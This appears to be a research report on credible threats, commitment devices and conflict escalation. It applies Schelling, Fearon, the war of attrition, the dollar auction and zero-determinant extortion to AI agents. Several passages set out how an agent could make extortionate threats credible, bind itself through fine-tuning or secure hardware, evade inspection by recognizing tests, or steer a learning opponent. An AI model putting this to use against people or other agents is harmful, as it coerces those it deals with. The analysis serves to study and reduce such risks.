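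Schelling thought the ideal device would be a small black box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and start a war if a certain number came up. Its owner could not stop it until the other side complied. Suppose Alice connects such a box to her button, with a 1 percent chance of firing each hour until Bob pays. Each hour costs him about $100 in expected losses and costs her about $5. Over 11 hours, the total risk passes 10 percent. If Bob is sure that the box will run for at least that long, he should pay immediately.

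Alice's expected loss over those 11 hours is about $52, instead of the $500 she would lose by pressing the button outright. This makes the threat easier to believe, but it doesn't fully explain why Bob should believe it. Bob may wait for her to lose her nerve if she can turn the box off. If she can't, she has bound herself as described above, only with a smaller expected loss.

Schelling argues that a real crisis carries its own risk of disaster, so nobody needs to build a device to create one. When armies go on alert, the danger of a false alarm or an unauthorized act goes up whether or not either government wants it to. A state that provokes a crisis therefore runs some risk of war even if it is certain that its opponent would never deliberately start one. Avoiding war in one crisis is little evidence that provoking crises is safe. Automated systems that react to each other in ways their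 owners cannot predict could create the same kind of risk. Threats of this sort work only because they carry a real risk of disaster, so if enough agents use them, a disaster will eventually happen.

### Carrying out part of the threat

Schelling also suggests dividing a threat into small pieces. If a donor country threatens to end all foreign aid over a minor misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, because ending the aid would hurt both governments. A threat to cut the aid a little after each misuse is more plausible, and the first few cuts show that the donor is serious.

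Suppose Alice can press her button in 20 stages, each costing her $25 and destroying $500 of Bob's money. After Bob refuses her demand, she carries out one stage and repeats the demand. Bob now has $9,500 left to protect and some evidence that she is willing to continue.

But each stage leaves Alice with less to threaten, and there is a last stage, just as the chain store has a last town. After 19 stages Bob has only $500, so he cannot pay $1,000, and Alice has nothing to gain from the twentieth. If both of them reason backward from there, her first stage should not frighten him. It works only if it makes him suspect that she would continue even with nothing to gain, so partial punishment depends on the same uncertainty as reputation does.

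The tactic requires harm that can be inflicted in degrees. Many threats against computer systems could meet this requirement, since an attacker can slow a service down before shutting it off. A target can use the tactic too. If Alice has threatened to punish some act, Bob can approach it in steps so small that none seems to justify carrying out the threat.

### Anger

People often punish others when nobody else is watching, even if doing so leaves the punisher worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Accepting any positive amount pays better than rejecting it, but people typically reject offers they consider unfair.

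*Credible Threats*, a working draft by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), proposes that anger can make a threat credible, and that the threat itself helps to produce the anger. In one version of their game, the first player can Share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or Grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money always accepts.

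In their model, a player's frustration is the gap between what he expected to get and the most he can still get. If the second player expected her to share, he expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. His payoff is his own money minus θ × 10 × her money, where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. If he accepts, she gets $17 and his payoff is 3 − 170θ. If he punishes, his payoff is 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he is not frustrated and accepts the $3.

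A threat can change which of these happens. He tells her that he will punish a grab. If she believes him, and he believes that she does, he expects her to share. A grab would then frustrate him, and he would want to punish it. If he did not expect the threat to work, he would not want to punish a grab, and the threat would be empty.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. In half of the 16 sessions, the second player could send the first a message of up to 140 characters, while the other sessions allowed no messages. Participants played 20 rounds with randomly chosen partners, and the cost of punishing ranged from $1 to $5. In some of the games, the first player had to grab twice before the second could respond, and any message came between the two grabs.

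First players shared 58 percent of the time when messages were possible and 41 percent when they were not. More than half of the messages contained threats. In the simpler version of the game, 66 percent of first players shared after a threat, compared with 46 percent after some other message. When the first player grabbed anyway, second players punished 43 percent of the time if they had made a threat and 18 percent if they had sent another kind of message.

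The increase in sharing is solid evidence that allowing messages deters people, because it compares separate groups of sessions. The gap between 43 and 18 percent is harder to interpret, because the second players chose whether to threaten. Those who sent more threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers, so the threats may partly have revealed an existing readiness to punish. The overall rate of punishment after a grab was about 30 percent both with and without messages. That comparison is also flawed, because messages changed which first players grabbed. The second players' stated plans do not have this problem, and they changed in the predicted direction. In the simpler game, second players put their chance of punishing at 45 percent on average when they could send messages and 38 percent when they could not.

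Even so, most people whose threats failed did not carry them out. A 43 percent chance of punishment would still easily frighten Bob.

A similar mechanism could work in an AI agent even if it feels nothing. Clifton's agenda suggests that systems trained by imitating people, or by playing against other agents, might pick up humanlike habits such as rejecting unfair offers. An agent with such a habit could make a credible threat without a commitment device. The other party would have to know about the habit, though, and a model's signals can differ from its later behavior.

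### Devices for AI agents

Software offers several ways to bind an agent more firmly than anger or reputation could, but Alice still has to convince Bob that she has used one of them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* treats the ability to commit as the ability to give others an accurate picture of what one will do, and Bob's picture of Alice's AI agent depends on what he can check.

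**Inspectable code.** Alice could show Bob her agent's program. If it is a few lines long and fires the button at noon unless $1,000 has arrived, he can read it. But he must also establish that this is the program running and that its output controls the button. Clifton's agenda describes the second problem with two robots whose programs each choose a move, which the robot then has to make by pressing a button. Reading a robot's program does not prove that the robot will press the button for the chosen move.

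Most advanced AI agents are large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of readable instructions. Bob could ask for a copy of the agent and stage refusals to see how it responds, but the copy might recognize the test, or the real situation might differ in some detail that matters. Interpretability methods, which try to work out how a network reaches its decisions, can add evidence. However, explaining a network's past decisions doesn't prove what it will do in one rare situation, especially if its owner has tried to hide something. According to the forum post, such proof is likely to be hardest to get when one agent is much more capable than the other. A more optimistic commenter thought a network's true intentions may be easier to detect than to conceal.

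One alternative is to build the agent from parts that are each simple enough to examine. This may limit what the agent can do, and the agent can still be dishonest even if one of its parts is trustworthy. Alice could also have set up something outside the program before the inspection, such as a timer that cuts power to the button.

**A bound successor.** Alice could hand over to a new agent with different goals. Companies do something similar when they hire a manager to keep the firm in a market regardless of profit. A competitor will find such a manager harder to scare off than an owner who cares about profit. With an AI successor, Bob has to check its goals and confirm that Alice cannot recall, overrule or bribe it. If the successor is as complex as Alice, its goals are no easier to check than hers. The post suggests training a narrow agent for one negotiation while the other party watches.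 That would make the agent's origins easier to check, but a more general agent might still have to carry out its decisions, and Bob would need to trust that agent too.

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further to change its behaviour. Alice could fine-tune her agent until it always presses after a refusal. She could give Bob the training data and a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that he could later check whether a file he was shown was that model. He could also test how often the model presses in the situations he thinks to try. But he cannot tell from examining the new model whether she has deleted the old one. She could switch back to the old model after he refuses, or train the new one to behave differently, so fine-tuning binds her only if something else prevents her from replacing or retraining the model.

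**Tamper-resistant hardware.** A secure chip can run a fixed program, resist attempts to alter it, and issue a signed statement of which program it is running. This addresses the risk that Alice swaps the program, provided that Bob trusts the manufacturer and believes that Alice cannot break the chip, disconnect it or feed it false information. But if the program is a neural network, knowing that it is running does not let Bob predict what it will do. A secure chip running a very simple rule is therefore the easiest combination to verify. Such a device cannot make exceptions, so it would carry out the threat even if a bank delayed Bob's payment until one minute past a noon deadline.

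**Contracts.** No court would enforce a contract that obliged Alice to ruin Bob, but a smart contract runs without a court. Alice could deposit $600 in one that returns the money only if Bob pays or she presses the button, and otherwise destroys it. She would then have no Carol to renegotiate with, and anybody could read the terms and see the deposit. Bob would still have to trust the source the contract uses to check whether she pressed the button. He would also need to know that nobody had secretly agreed to compensate her for a lost deposit.

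If Bob cannot check a device himself, he might rely on someone who can. The post describes a hypothetical case in which several AI agents jointly build a much more powerful system whose only task is to verify their commitments, though the resources required might outweigh the benefit to the agents. Using existing trust would take fewer resources. If A and C do not trust each other but both trust B, B can vouch for each to the other.

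A network like this would probably help peaceful agreements more than threats. Two agents that want to trade both benefit from proving that they will keep their promises, so each has a reason to open itself to inspection and share the cost. But Bob has no reason to help Alice prove that she will ruin him. According to the post, helpful commitments should therefore generally be easier to make credible than extortionate ones, with simple automatic devices as the main exception.

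That exception could be large. Alice only has to convince Bob that the risk is above his 10 percent threshold, and a crude device that he can easily see might be enough. By contrast, a trading partner who risks $10,000 to gain $1,000 would want to be more than 90 percent sure that the other side will keep its promise.

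## How conflict escalates when both sides would prefer a settlement

Alice and Bob would both prefer some payment to seeing the button pressed, and wars are similar. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) noted that both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever settlement a war ends in, both would have been better off reaching it without the war. He asked what stops rational leaders from doing so, and thought that most existing explanations of war didn't answer this. The lack of a world government, for example, explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose to when an agreement would leave both sides better off.

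### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B, which could be states or AI agents acting for rival firms, both want a prize worth 1. They can divide it in any proportion, or fight and let the winner take everything. A would win 60 percent of the time, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. B gets more than 0.3 whenever A's share is below 0.7, so both should prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a fight.

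In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width equals the total cost of fighting. Making A stronger shifts the range but does not close it. This holds if neither side minds risk. If they dislike risk, the range is wider, because an agreed split spares them the gamble of a fight.

Fearon identified three reasons why rational parties might fight even when both would prefer a settlement. They may have private information that they have a motive to misrepresent, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be indivisible. AI Safety Book, an online textbook, gives much the same list for AI agents.

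### Private information

Now suppose B does not know how strong A is. B thinks there is a one in four chance that A is strong and would win a fight 80 percent of the time. Otherwise A is weak and would win 60 percent of the time. A strong A will accept 0.7 or more, and a weak A will accept 0.5 or more. B can make one offer, and A will fight if the offer is too low.

| B offers A | If A is weak (3 in 4) | If A is strong (1 in 4) | B's average |
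|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | A accepts, B keeps 0.5 | A fights, B gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.4 |

B does better on average by offering 0.5, although this leads to a fight one time in four. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a risk-return trade-off, in which the best offer usually carries some risk of war. With these numbers, B should offer 0.5 as long as it thinks A is more likely to be weak than strong. If fighting cost each side more than 0.3, B would make the safe offer instead.

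B learns nothing if A says it is strong, because a weak A would say the same thing. If B believed it, the weak A would get 0.7 instead of 0.5. In July 1914, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to say this even if it was bluffing.

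A is more convincing if it does something that a weak agent would not dare to do, such as mobilizing troops. Fearon warns that such signals often work because they raise the risk of war, which a weak agent fears more. A may also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. If they had persuaded the Russians of this, they might have reached a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

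*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The example above supports this. B makes the same offer whether A is strong or weak, so B cannot predict from what it knows which disputes will end in a fight.

Private information also explains the start of wars better than their length. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. Powell adds that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. In the example above, B would always prefer to pay A off once it knew how strong A was. Powell therefore looked for causes of war that remain when neither side has private information.

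### Deals that nobody can enforce

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate.

A large advantage to attacking first can rule out a settlement. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 45 percent of the time if B does. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 to A, so A will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. It is worth 0.45 to B, so B will keep the peace only if A gets at most 0.55. No split satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between A's chances, here 0.3, is larger than the combined losses from fighting, here 0.2.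 Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes every other obstacle to a deal more dangerous.

A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose a prize worth 1 is available today and another tomorrow, whoever wins a fight today gets both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A would win 20 percent of the time today but 80 percent of the time tomorrow. Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to B and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A. Both would be better off if B took all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's. But tomorrow A could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would not settle for 0.4. The most B can count on without fighting is all of today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's, or 1.3 in total,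 so B attacks today.

B attacks because of the peace terms it would have to accept tomorrow, not because it fears that A will attack then. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the value to A of fighting rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while keeping the peace saves only 0.2. A concession can also shift power itself. For example, a side that gives up a strategic plateau like the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, is weaker when the next demand comes.

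*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one succeeds.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some prizes seem impossible to share. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, for example, set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could in principle lead rational states to fight, but doubted that they often do, because states can usually pay each other or include other issues in the deal. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid a war.

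Powell argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. A and B could agree to a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Clifton suggests that the two sides might set the odds with a war simulator that both trust. But whoever loses the draw can still choose to fight.

### The war of attrition

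So far in this report, a fight has been a single event. In many conflicts, though, the sides escalate, each raising the harm or the stakes in response to the other. The simplest model of how losses build up over time is the war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to study contests between animals.

Suppose two parties want a prize worth 100 that they cannot divide. Each pays 1 a minute until one of them gives up, and the other then takes the prize. Staying another minute is worthwhile only if there is at least a 1 percent chance that the other will give up in that minute. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both follow the same strategy, each gives up at random at a rate of 1 percent a minute. The contest then lasts 50 minutes on average. Together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, so neither can expect to gain anything.

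In about 37 percent of contests, the two sides' joint cost exceeds the value of the prize. In about 14 percent, the contest lasts more than 100 minutes, and even the winner would have done better to leave at the start. If the two sides had tossed a coin at the start and kept to the result, each would have gained 50 on average.

The game also has equilibria in which nobody loses anything. If both players expect A never to give up, B leaves at once. A shared expectation about who should yield would prevent the fight, as in Myerson's example of two people who both want an asset.

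The random equilibrium is less plausible when one party wants the prize more than the other. Suppose it is worth 200 to A and 100 to B. Each party must give up at a rate that makes the other indifferent between staying and leaving, so A gives up at 1 percent a minute and B at half a percent. B therefore wins two times out of three, although it values the prize less. The model is probably more useful for estimating how much evenly matched parties can lose than for predicting who will win.

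### The dollar auction

In *The Dollar Auction game*, Shubik (1971) introduced a game that works in a similar way. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Bids rise in steps of five cents. Suppose one person has bid 95 cents and another has bid a dollar. The first will lose 95 cents by stopping, but only five cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. If the first person makes that bid, the second faces the same choice.

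Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, worked out how rational bidders would play. In one equilibrium, once two people are competing, the one who is behind bids again nine times out of ten, however high the price is. Bidding again adds ten cents to what that person has to pay, but it also gives a one in ten chance that the rival will stop, which is worth ten cents. If the bids start at five and ten cents, the two will pay more than a dollar between them about 39 percent of the time, and the winning bid alone will exceed a dollar about 14 percent of the time. These figures are nearly the same as in the war of attrition.

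Shubik conjectured that the auctioneer in his dollar auction would take in more than a dollar, but Ødegaard and Zheng found that no equilibrium brings in more than that on average. In the best equilibrium for the bidders, somebody offers five cents and nobody else bids, because they all expect a second bid to start a ruinous contest. There are infinitely many equilibria between these extremes. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that people who bid too much may have failed to coordinate on one of them.

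The usual explanation for escalation is the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. In classroom and laboratory dollar auctions, people tend to bid past the point where it makes sense, and the auctioneer makes a large profit. Some of this overbidding may happen because students misunderstand the rules or doubt that they will really have to pay. But if auctioneers take in more than a dollar on average, the bidders cannot all be playing the same equilibrium.

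*The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2019) compared individuals with groups in a laboratory and found that they rarely reached the equilibrium. Groups made better decisions on average, but individuals did nearly as well by the final rounds. This suggests that much of the escalation comes from inexperience. The improvement doesn't show whether players learned to ignore their sunk costs or learned what to expect from each other.

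With a third bidder, someone who has fallen behind can jump ahead of both leaders or wait for them to exhaust themselves. Ødegaard and Zheng found equilibria in which the lowest bidder keeps catching up until the gap becomes too large, and all three expect to keep some of the gains.

### Defensive moves that look hostile

Conflict can also escalate between parties who only want to be safe. The security dilemma is that a state's efforts to protect itself can make other states less secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in an influential 1978 article. Fearon notes that the dilemma would disappear if states could commit to using their weapons only for defence. In the spiral model, which Jervis discussed in a 1976 book, each side arms out of fear, takes the other's arms as a sign of hostility, and arms further.

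The game of Stag Hunt, with payoffs from Clifton's agenda, shows how fear can be enough. A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side wants to arm if the other doesn't. But B doesn't want to be the only unarmed side, so it should arm if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that A will.

Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is aggressive. B then sees A buy a new defensive system, which an aggressive A would always do. A peaceful A would also buy the system half the time, just to be safe. If B knows this, its estimate rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, and it can still hold back. If B wrongly believes that a peaceful A would buy the system only a tenth of the time, its estimate rises to 71 percent, and it arms. A now has to interpret B's weapons and may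 make the same mistake.

Fearon objects that this does not explain why A cannot just tell B that the system is defensive, since two peaceful sides would both want the truth to come out. But an aggressive A would say the same thing, so this is another case of private information. Fearon thinks that if coordination were the only problem, a small number of states would easily solve it by talking. Schelling had worried that two sides might each attack only because they feared the other was about to, but Powell argued in 1989 that this could not happen between rational adversaries. The spiral therefore requires either hidden motives or errors of judgment. Only experiments can show how prone AI agents are to misreading their rivals as hostile.

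### What the models imply for AI agents

An AI agent that ignored sunk costs could still escalate a conflict. In the war of attrition, neither party cares what it has already spent, yet together they spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. Planning to stop after 50 minutes does not help, because the agent will then have the same reasons to stay as it had at the start. A firm spending limit could help. According to Ødegaard and Zheng, earlier models of the dollar auction removed the escalation by giving every bidder the same budget. If bidders all know when the money will run out, they can reason backward from that point. Owners could easily build such a limit into software, but each would want its own agent to have the highest limit.

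A person has less time to step in when agents act faster. If each round of the war of attrition brings a loss of 1 and takes a minute, 82 percent of contests are still going after ten minutes. If a round takes a second, the average contest ends in less than a minute and almost none last ten minutes, so a supervisor who needs ten minutes to react will nearly always be too late. The agents lose the same amount on average in both cases.

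Copies of the same agent can have trouble deciding which of them should yield, because two copies that follow the same fixed rule and have the same information will give up at the same moment. If the rule is never to give up first, the fight would ruin them both. They could avoid the fight by tossing a coin at the start or by following a shared convention, such as letting whichever arrived first have the prize.

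An agent that takes its instructions literally can close the bargaining range. Suppose A's owner tells it to win a contract, and A places no value on winning part of it. A would then rather fight, which is still worth 0.5 to it, than accept any split. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of the whole contract would be worth 0.6 to A, so both sides could still avoid a fight if their owners let them gamble.

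If B could see how strong A was, it would have no reason to gamble. It would offer 0.7 to a strong A and 0.5 to a weak one, and they would never fight. But when B makes the only offer, a strong A gets 0.7 whether or not B can see its strength, so it gains nothing by revealing it. A may also fear, as Japan did in 1904, that B will use what it learns to fight better. A program that could prove one fact about itself and keep the rest secret would reduce this risk. Transparency would not help if A is about to become much stronger, because B would have a reason to attack early even if nothing were secret.

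### What is still conjecture

It is unclear how quickly power will shift between competing AI agents. If a software update can make an agent much more capable overnight, a rival that expects it may have a reason to attack before it arrives. Updates that reach both sides at once would not create this problem. It is also unclear whether speed will favour attack. A fast agent might disable its rival before the rival can respond, but software can also watch for attacks continuously. Fearon's condition compares the advantage of striking first with the losses from fighting, and nobody yet has good figures for either.

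Similar agents might find it easier to agree on who would win. Fearon argues that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, and that when they don't, it is because their reasoning is limited in some way. Two copies of one model would at least share those limits. But rival owners are likely to give their copies different information and tell them to keep it secret.

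AI agents may not ignore sunk costs. Those that learned from human writing could have picked up the habit of continuing a losing effort because of what they have already spent on it, and the dollar auction experiments tested only people. It is just as uncertain how literally agents will take their instructions. An owner who tells an agent to win a contract might be happy with 60 percent of it, and a capable agent might realize this or ask.

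## Extortion in repeated games and by agents that learn

Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can make threats without saying anything, because each can make its next move depend on the other's last one. Suppose Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times with no one watching, so neither can build a reputation with others. Their payoffs are as follows, with Alice's listed first.

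| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two players played only once, both would defect and each would get 1. In a long game without a known last round, each can reward the other's cooperation and punish defection. A player's score is its average payoff per round.

The simplest strategies depend only on the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperates if the other player cooperated last time and always defects if not. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against an opponent who remembers only the last round. If Alice remembers only the last round, then for any strategy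 Bob uses, there is one based only on the last round that he could use instead, and Alice would get the same score.

### An unequal split that Bob cannot prevent

Press and Dyson also showed that Alice can enforce this relation between the two scores, whatever Bob does:

Alice's score − P = χ × (Bob's score − P)

P is the payoff of mutual defection, which is 1 here. A player's surplus is its score minus P. Alice chooses an extortion factor χ (chi) of at least 1. If she chooses 3, her surplus will be three times Bob's. The second column below shows one strategy that achieves this.

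| Previous round | Chance that Alice cooperates | Alice's surplus minus three times Bob's |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows why the strategy works, using a short proof from *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013). From one round to the next, Alice's chance of cooperating changes by 1/26 of the number in that column. After both cooperate, for instance, it falls from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. After only Bob cooperates, it rises from 0 to 7/26. A probability cannot keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game these changes average out to zero. The numbers in the third column must then average zero too, so Alice's surplus is three times Bob's however Bob plays.

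Press and Dyson called such strategies "zero-determinant" after a step in their proof. Bob can change how much there is to divide, but not the ratio.

| Bob's strategy | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

His best reply is to cooperate every time. Alice then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and takes advantage of him in the other four. She gets more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation, and he gets much less.

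Alice can demand more, but with a factor of 10, Bob's best score falls to 1.31 while hers rises only to 4.13. As the factor grows without limit, her score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, so he has almost no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the split is equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

### Why this counts as a threat

Alice has announced nothing, but Bob can learn her terms by playing. Whenever he cooperates less, she does too, and he ends up worse off. He learns from this, as he would from an explicit threat, that she will hurt him if he does not do as she wants. If he goes from full cooperation to none, he loses 0.91 a round and she loses 2.73, so carrying out the threat does her a lot of harm.

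It is less clear that this is extortion in the strict sense, because that depends on what Alice and Bob would otherwise have done. If they would have cooperated and received 3 each, her strategy leaves him worse off even when he complies. If they would have defected and received 1 each, he gains by complying, and she is only driving a hard bargain. The formula measures both scores relative to mutual defection, which fits the second reading better, despite the strategy's name.

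Press and Dyson compare Bob's position to that of the second player in the Ultimatum Game, who can accept an unfair offer or reject it and lose his own share. Resisting makes sense if Alice might respond by lowering her factor, and she loses three points for every point he gives up. But if she has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, his resistance achieves nothing.

### Extortioners in a population

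Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each uses a factor of 3, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they defect forever and get 1 each. This becomes a serious weakness if successful strategies spread, because a successful extortioner will then meet other extortioners more often.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which players tended to copy whoever earned more and occasionally tried something new. When players could use any strategy based on the last round, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with the settings they used. Larger populations mostly settled near "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move last time. Extortioners helped these populations reach this strategy. They do as well as anyone among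 constant defectors, so they can spread by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then replace them.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favoured generous strategies instead. A generous player cooperates fully with anyone who cooperates fully, and if the scores fall short of 3, she bears the larger part of the loss. Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies. When only zero-determinant strategies could compete, the populations moved to generosity. When every strategy based on the last round was allowed, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most stable generous strategies than chance would predict.

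Generosity has a limit, however. In a population of 100, for every point the generous player loses compared with mutual cooperation, her opponent must lose at least about 0.51, or a strategy that takes advantage of her can spread. Stewart and Plotkin also found a strategy that can displace win-stay, lose-shift. The two studies therefore differ on which strategy does best, but in both, extortion does not last in a large population. An extortionate AI agent that sold well would have the same problem, because it would increasingly meet copies of itself.

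This protection disappears when the extortioners and their targets belong to separate populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (smaller organisms that live in or on a host). When both evolved at the same speed, everyone ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, the hosts became extortioners and gained a surplus more than ten times as large as the symbionts'. The hosts profited because they kept their terms in place long enough for the symbionts to adapt to them. A large trading platform that rarely changes its policy might gain a similar advantage over sellers whose software adjusts every day.

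### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against computer programs without telling them that their opponents were programs. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Thirty students faced an extortionate program and thirty a generous one, and each kind came in a mild and a strong version. The strong extortionate program used an extortion factor of 3.

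The extortionate program beat its opponents, as the mathematics guarantees, but earned only 19.2 cents a round. It would have earned about 37 cents if they had always cooperated. The strongly generous program earned 23.7 cents, although its opponents earned more. Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortioners and 68 percent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated.

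A student who cooperated 10 percent less often against the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that they had cared about equality. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski doubted that the students had simply not had time to learn that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

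Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) showed in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that time does matter, as does what people know about their opponent. They had 256 students play against the strong versions of the same two strategies for either 60 or 500 rounds. Half of the students knew that they were playing a computer. Among those who did not know, generosity earned more at both lengths. Among those who knew, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds extortion earned 2.94 a round and generosity only 2.26. In the last 60 of those 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation.

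This fits Press and Dyson's argument well. Punishing an opponent is useful only if it might relent, which a person might do but a fixed program cannot. People may treat an AI agent as either one. They would know it was software, but they might also think it could change its strategy, or that its owner was watching and could overrule it.

People also try extortion, but D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that they succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down. Unequal power helps the extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 29 players could have a partner replaced, and 13 of them behaved extortionately. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents on average and their partners earned 16.1,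 while the other 16 players earned 22.1.

Incentives to beat an opponent also encourage extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game than generous players did in a version without a bonus. They earned more only when a €10 bonus for competitiveness was included, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. An owner who rewards an AI agent for outdoing a rival, instead of for what it earns, could encourage the same behavior.

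### Extorting an agent that learns

Bob can give in to Alice's strategy without understanding it. Suppose he is a naive learner, meaning he makes whatever small changes raise his own score and treats Alice's behaviour as fixed. At first, both always defect.

Bob then tries cooperating for one round, which lowers his payoff by 1, and goes back to defecting. Alice has a 7 in 26 chance of cooperating in the next round, and each time she cooperates, there is an even chance that she will do so again. Bob gets 5 instead of 1 whenever she cooperates, which adds about 2.15 to his payoff on average. Cooperating once therefore gains him about 1.15 overall, so he starts cooperating more often. Further small increases also raise his payoff, and he eventually cooperates all the time.

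Press and Dyson tested this on a computer with an extortion factor of 5. Their learner reached full cooperation in every run, whichever of its probabilities were easiest to change. The extortioner then scored 3.94 and the learner 1.59. They tried many more cases and found no exceptions, but they did not prove that the learner always reaches full cooperation.

Alice can also steer a learner by setting his score. If she cooperates with probability 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four possible rounds, in the order of the table above, Bob scores exactly 2 whatever he does. Other strategies of this kind can fix his score anywhere between 1 and 3. By switching between them, she could reward Bob for almost any habit and so train him to adopt it. She has to switch slowly, because she needs to watch him for a while to judge his habits.

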